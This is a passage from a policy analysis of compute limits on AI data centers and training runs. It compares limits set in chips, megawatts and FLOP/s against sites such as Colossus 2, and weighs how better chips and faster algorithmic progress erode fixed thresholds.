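| Executive Order 14110, 2023 | 10^20 FLOP/s | Registration | 101,000 | 10^20 | 146 MW | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| SB 1047, 2024 (vetoed) | 10^20 FLOP/s | Checks on customers | 101,000 | 10^20 | 146 MW | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| Aguirre, 2025 | 10^20 FLOP/s | Cap on one AI system | 101,000 | 10^20 | 146 MW | 2.8 hours | 12 days |

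The table leaves out the export quotas of January 2025, which applied to countries and companies rather than sites. Some well-known proposals have no figure to convert. The September 2026 essay on breakout time gives no value for its limit, N, Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty leaves countries to agree on a threshold, and the MAGIC proposal sets none.

A site at any of the limits of 20 megawatts or more could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP within four months, the usual length of a leading run. Officials could use these limits to learn where such a run might happen, or to stop new sites from adding to the total, but a site just below the limit would still be large enough for the run. Only the three limits of 16 chips or fewer would delay a run of 10^24 FLOP by more than about a month.

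### What the limits would catch in late 2026

The largest site, Colossus 2, exceeds every number in the table and is still growing. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked it second on November 6, with 946 megawatts of IT power, behind Amazon's New Carlisle site with 1,037. Epoch AI now ranks Colossus 2 first, with 1,246 megawatts.

Two smaller sites rank differently depending on the unit. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026), Meta's site in Aiken, South Carolina, has 147,000 H100-equivalents and 129 megawatts of IT power. Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 H100-equivalents but needs 170 megawatts, because Huawei's chips do less computing per watt. The next table divides each site's size by each limit, whether or not that limit would apply in the site's country.

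| Limit | Colossus 2 | Meta, Aiken | Huawei, Horinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100-equivalents | 92,000 times | 9,200 times | 5,100 times |
| 500 kW of IT power | 2,500 times | 260 times | 340 times |
| 10^18 FLOP/s | 1,460 times | 146 times | 80 times |
| 20 MW | 81 times | 8.4 times | 11 times |
| 50 MW | 32 times | 3.4 times | 4.4 times |
| 10^20 FLOP/s | 15 times | 1.5 times | 0.8 times |

Of the two smaller sites, Horinger is larger than Aiken in megawatts but little more than half its size in FLOP/s, which puts it below the executive order's threshold. A treaty between the United States and China would therefore be stricter on China if it set limits in megawatts rather than FLOP/s, at least while Chinese chips remain less efficient.

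But a limit in megawatts is easier to check from outside. In its November 6 update, Epoch AI cut its estimate for another Huawei site, in Wuhu, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents after changing its view of which chips were inside. Its estimate of the site's power fell only from 199 to 197 megawatts. Epoch AI says its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. An error of that size wouldn't matter for Colossus 2, but it could put a site like Horinger on the wrong side of the 10^20 line.

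The average site in Epoch AI's catalog has about 159 megawatts of IT power, roughly eight times a 20-megawatt limit. The catalog mostly covers sites that will reach about 100 megawatts when finished, so it can't show how many more sites would exceed a 20-megawatt limit than a 50-megawatt one.

When President Biden signed the executive order in October 2023, every site in Epoch AI's records was below its threshold. The largest site had about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024. Colossus 1 was almost exactly at the threshold that September, with about 100,000, and had doubled in size by February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order. By the end of May 2026, about 20 sites in Epoch AI's data were above the threshold, so a register based on it would now cover much of the industry.

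#### Fixed and moving thresholds

The computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continues, in a year a limit set at the computing power of today's largest site will be less than a third of what the largest site then has, and in three years about a thirty-fifth. The trend may not last. Epoch AI expected longer construction times to slow the growth of AI computing, with each tenfold increase in scale adding about a year between planning a project and using it. Even so, Microsoft plans to have 2,263 megawatts of IT power at its Wisconsin site in 2028, almost twice as much as Colossus 2 has now.

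Training thresholds have the same problem. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) counted about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26 in April 2025. It forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run so far would instead catch a median of 14 to 16 new models a year, with little change from year to year.

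Erben and colleagues favor this kind of target for the European Union and suggest using computation to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. A register of sites could work the same way, with a threshold set at a tenth of the largest site. That threshold would now be about 147,000 H100-equivalents and would rise as the largest site grew, which would keep the paperwork manageable.

A cap should not rise with the largest site, because it would then permit whatever the leading company had already built. A register whose threshold rises this way also stops covering sites that stay the same size, even though better algorithms make those sites more dangerous each year.

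### How better chips change each unit

#### Megawatts

A limit in megawatts becomes looser whenever chips do more computing per watt. On November 1, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, gained 100,800 of NVIDIA's B300 chips. By Epoch AI's figures, they added 255,000 H100-equivalents and 206 megawatts of IT power, or about 0.81 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. A 20-megawatt site full of them would have

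15,400 kW ÷ 0.81 kW ≈ 19,000 H100-equivalents,

against 10,600 with H100s. It would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 62 days instead of 110. Google's newest chips at Anthropic's Lake Mariner site need even less power, about 0.72 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, which raises the number to roughly 21,400.

An 80 percent increase is less than the usual trend predicts. The B300 came about three years after the H100, and growth of 1.6 times a year would have made it four times as efficient. But the comparison uses 8-bit speed, so it leaves out improvements in 4-bit arithmetic, which companies can use to run finished models.

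#### Numbers of chips

A limit on the number of chips loosens faster than a limit on power, because each new chip can be larger and draw more electricity. A B300 counts as about two and a half H100s. Epoch AI's projections for a planned site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, imply that NVIDIA's next chip, Rubin, will count as about nine. A rule that applied only to projects of more than 1,000 chips would then exempt a site with 1,000 Rubins, which would have the speed of about 9,000 H100s. The rule would also be needlessly strict on owners of old chips.

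Converting to H100-equivalents solves this problem. Scher and colleagues also limit a cluster's total memory to that of 16 H100s, or 1,280 gigabytes. Because H200s have more memory, only nine would fit under this limit. If chips' memory keeps growing faster than their speed, the limit will allow fewer H100-equivalents over time.

#### Operations per second

A limit in FLOP/s keeps the permitted computing speed the same over time, provided the law fixes the numerical precision. Better chips would let the owner reach that speed with a smaller building and a lower electricity bill.

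*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year, or 3.7 in five years. As hardware improves, violating a fixed limit becomes cheaper and easier to hide. Aguirre warns in *Keep the Future Human* that such a limit would also apply to smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually even to single chips. An owner of ordinary equipment could then need a license originally meant for a data center.

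### How fast algorithms improve

None of these units accounts for better software. Researchers usually measure software progress by how much less computation a developer needs each year to train a model of the same ability. The usual figure of threefold a year comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that in this study, the computation needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a margin of error from 4.5 to 14.3 months. At threefold a year, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024.

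Other estimates are close to this. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of about fourfold, and an estimate of about threefold based on the falling prices of open models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold.

Most newer estimates based on models' overall abilities are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into a single measure of ability. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses a different index of test results. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) reviews both, along with the earlier work.

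| Estimate | Yearly reduction in computation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 study, with updated data | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct comparison of models | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | |
| MIRI, author's overall guess | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI, author's overall guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

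The 60-fold figure in MIRI's essay *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is an average weighted by the author's judgment of which levels of ability matter most. One reader thought that 60-fold was too high but that threefold was too low.

The ranges are so wide because the data are poor. In the simplest method, researchers choose a level of ability, list the models that reached it with less computation than any before them, and measure how fast the required computation fell. Often there are only a few such models, and companies rarely publish how much computation they used. The Epoch AI review gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training computation. If computation fell fivefold every month, it would fall by an absurd 244 million-fold in a year.

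Statistical models avoid such results but need stronger assumptions. The Epoch AI author admits that one of his papers treated all laboratories as equally good at a given time, and says a critic thinks this may have made progress look up to nine times too fast. Developers can also train models to do well on tests without making them much more useful. But most of the studies miss much of the recent improvement in post-training.

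On this evidence, threefold progress is a cautious estimate and tenfold is a reasonable best guess. A government that set a limit assuming threefold progress would be taking a considerable risk.

#### Catching up and moving ahead

Many of these studies measure how little computation developers need to match an ability that some model already has. Matching an ability is easier than reaching a new one because developers can train a small model on the output of a larger one, called the teacher. This method is known as distillation. The review describes an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities and took 3 percent as much computation to train. A distilled model can't easily surpass its teacher, and the usual count of its training computation leaves out the computation used to train the teacher.

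The right rate to use when setting a limit therefore depends on whether today's best models are already dangerous. If they are, a violator only has to copy them, and the higher estimates apply. If the danger would come only from abilities that no model has yet, progress toward those abilities may be slower.

#### Progress that depends on scale

A cap might slow the improvement of algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that some inventions save more computation in large training runs than in small ones. In the experiments, replacing an older design called the LSTM with a modern transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and by a factor of 26 at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If the pattern continued to 10^23 FLOP, the factor would be more than 20,000.

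Past progress may thus have come largely from using a few inventions in ever larger runs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* attributes 2,700-fold of a 6,930-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023 to such inventions. All other changes together gave only about a 2.6-fold improvement over those eleven years, or 9 percent a year. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that performance would have improved much less if training runs had not grown.

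If that's right, a ceiling on training would slow the growth of both computation and efficiency, and a fixed limit would last much longer than the tenfold estimate implies. But the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, so the result at 10^23 is an extrapolation across five powers of ten. They also didn't test improvements in training data, which the Epoch AI author thinks account for much of the recent progress. He notes that models improved over the previous year even though training computation grew little. A cap also wouldn't prevent the invention of another design as good as the transformer, which could suddenly bring a large gain at the permitted size.

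### What a fixed limit permits after one, three and five years

The next table compares what a site at each limit could do over time with what a site at the same limit can do today. A value of 10 means the site could train a model that, with current methods, would take ten times the computation available to such a site today. The rows for limits in megawatts also assume that computing per watt grows by a factor of 1.6 each year and that owners may install new chips.

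| Unit of the limit and state of research | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP/s, research on algorithms stops | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Megawatts, research on algorithms stops but chips improve | 1.6 | 4.1 | 10 |
| FLOP/s, research slows from tenfold a year to a quarter of that pace | 1.8 | 5.6 | 18 |
| FLOP/s, threefold progress continues | 3 | 27 | 243 |
| Megawatts, threefold progress continues | 4.8 | 111 | 2,500 |
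| FLOP/s, tenfold progress continues | 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Megawatts, tenfold progress continues | 16 | 4,100 | 1 million |

"A quarter of that pace" means that a tenfold gain takes four years instead of one. The five-year values for tenfold annual progress are probably too high. The Epoch AI author points out that, at that rate, methods would have become about a million times as efficient in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which he finds hard to believe.

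Even the rates of progress in the middle rows would undo most of the limits. Today a site at the 20-megawatt limit needs 110 days for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. After three years of threefold annual progress and better chips, it could train an equally capable model in about a day. The federal bill's freeze on upgrades would prevent part of this speedup.

To keep the same protection, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to a single H100 within 14 months at the tenfold rate, or two and a half years at the threefold rate. A temporary freeze might end before the difference between the two rates mattered much.

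#### What a halt on research leaves open

Even a perfect halt would not quite keep the first row of the table at 1, because known methods could still spread. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) compares how much different models achieve with the same amount of computation. In mathematics, models near the top were 186 times as efficient as those near the bottom. Some of that gap may come from developers training specifically for mathematics. Still, a weak laboratory could improve greatly by obtaining a strong one's methods, without discovering anything itself.

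Distillation adds to the problem, since a violator could train a small model on answers from a permitted large one. A halt should therefore prevent new abilities much better than it stops existing ones from spreading. This weakness matters less to MIRI, which mainly fears an AI far more capable than today's, than to people who worry about AI helping someone make biological weapons.

The same reasoning applies to running finished models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that the price of running an open model of a given quality on difficult science questions fell 3.2-fold a year (range 1.5 to 6.8), excluding the effect of cheaper hardware. To the extent that lower prices reflect less computation per answer, a site with fixed hardware can each year run about three times as many copies of an equally good model as the year before.

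### How much computing a dangerous AI needs

All these calculations show how a limit changes relative to its starting point. Whether that starting point is safe depends on how much computation a dangerous AI needs, and researchers' estimates of that differ by many powers of ten.

#### Comparisons with the brain

One approach is to estimate how many operations a second would match a human brain. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, starts from an estimate by the researcher Joseph Carlsmith of about 10^15 FLOP/s, roughly the speed of one H100. It raises this about thirtyfold because early AI systems may be much less efficient than the brain, giving 10^24 FLOP a year, or about 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s, for the hardest tasks. The model allows for an error of a factor of 100 in either direction.

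*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) puts the equivalent of one brain far higher, between 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP/s. The consequences for a large site are very different:

| Computing needed for one human-equivalent AI | H100s | Copies Colossus 2 could run |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 1 | 1.5 million |
| 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s | 32 | 46,000 |
| 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s | 101,000 to 1 million | 1 to 15 |

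On the lowest estimate, someone with 16 unmonitored H100s could run a small team of human-level AIs, while on the highest estimate, a site at the executive order's threshold could run at most one such AI.

The estimates differ partly because nobody knows how much of the brain's activity a computer would have to copy. One signal between two nerve cells might correspond to a single operation or to thousands, depending on how much of the chemistry affects thinking. An AI might also do the same work in a different way, just as a calculator multiplies without imitating a person. Brain comparisons are therefore weak evidence for any particular limit. They also estimate only the computation needed to run an AI, and training one takes far more.

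#### Extending the trend in training

Researchers can instead use scaling laws to estimate directly how much training is needed. A model whose writing was indistinguishable from a human expert's could presumably do much of the expert's work, so researchers extend the trend in prediction error to that point.

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* treats the answer as an upper bound, since an AI system may become able to do a job before it can imitate a person perfectly. To get a central estimate, the interactive model moves every value closer to 10^25 FLOP, keeping five-sevenths of the distance in powers of ten. For instance, an estimate of 10^32 FLOP would become 10^30, a hundredfold reduction. This adjustment is based on judgment rather than measurement.

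MIRI doubts that the method can set a limit at all while algorithms and data are changing. Erben and colleagues add that the link between a model's initial training and its abilities has weakened, as developers rely more on reasoning during use and on text written by other models.

#### Evidence from existing models

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the largest training runs have probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP. None of the resulting models has caused the sort of catastrophe facility limits are meant to prevent. This is some evidence against the lowest estimates, such as the suggestion by one reader of MIRI's post that 10^20 FLOP might be enough for superintelligence. But it only shows what developers have achieved with the methods they have used, and the reader was concerned with methods nobody has found yet.

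A thousand H100s could perform 10^20 operations in less than two minutes, 10^24 in 12 days and 10^27 in 32 years. No facility limit can help if the lowest number is right, but if the highest is right, even a limit of 1,000 chips leaves a very large margin, at least until algorithms improve.

People also mean different things by "dangerous AI". A model that helps a novice make a biological weapon may need much less training than one that can do AI research by itself, and an AI that could overpower humanity may need more than either. A limit low enough to prevent the third could still permit the first two.

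Any estimate of how large a training run must be to be dangerous also needs a date, because better algorithms achieve the same result with less compute. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then in a little over six years a run at MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP will match what a run at Aguirre's ceiling of 10^27 FLOP can produce today. If they become ten times as efficient each year, this will happen in three years.
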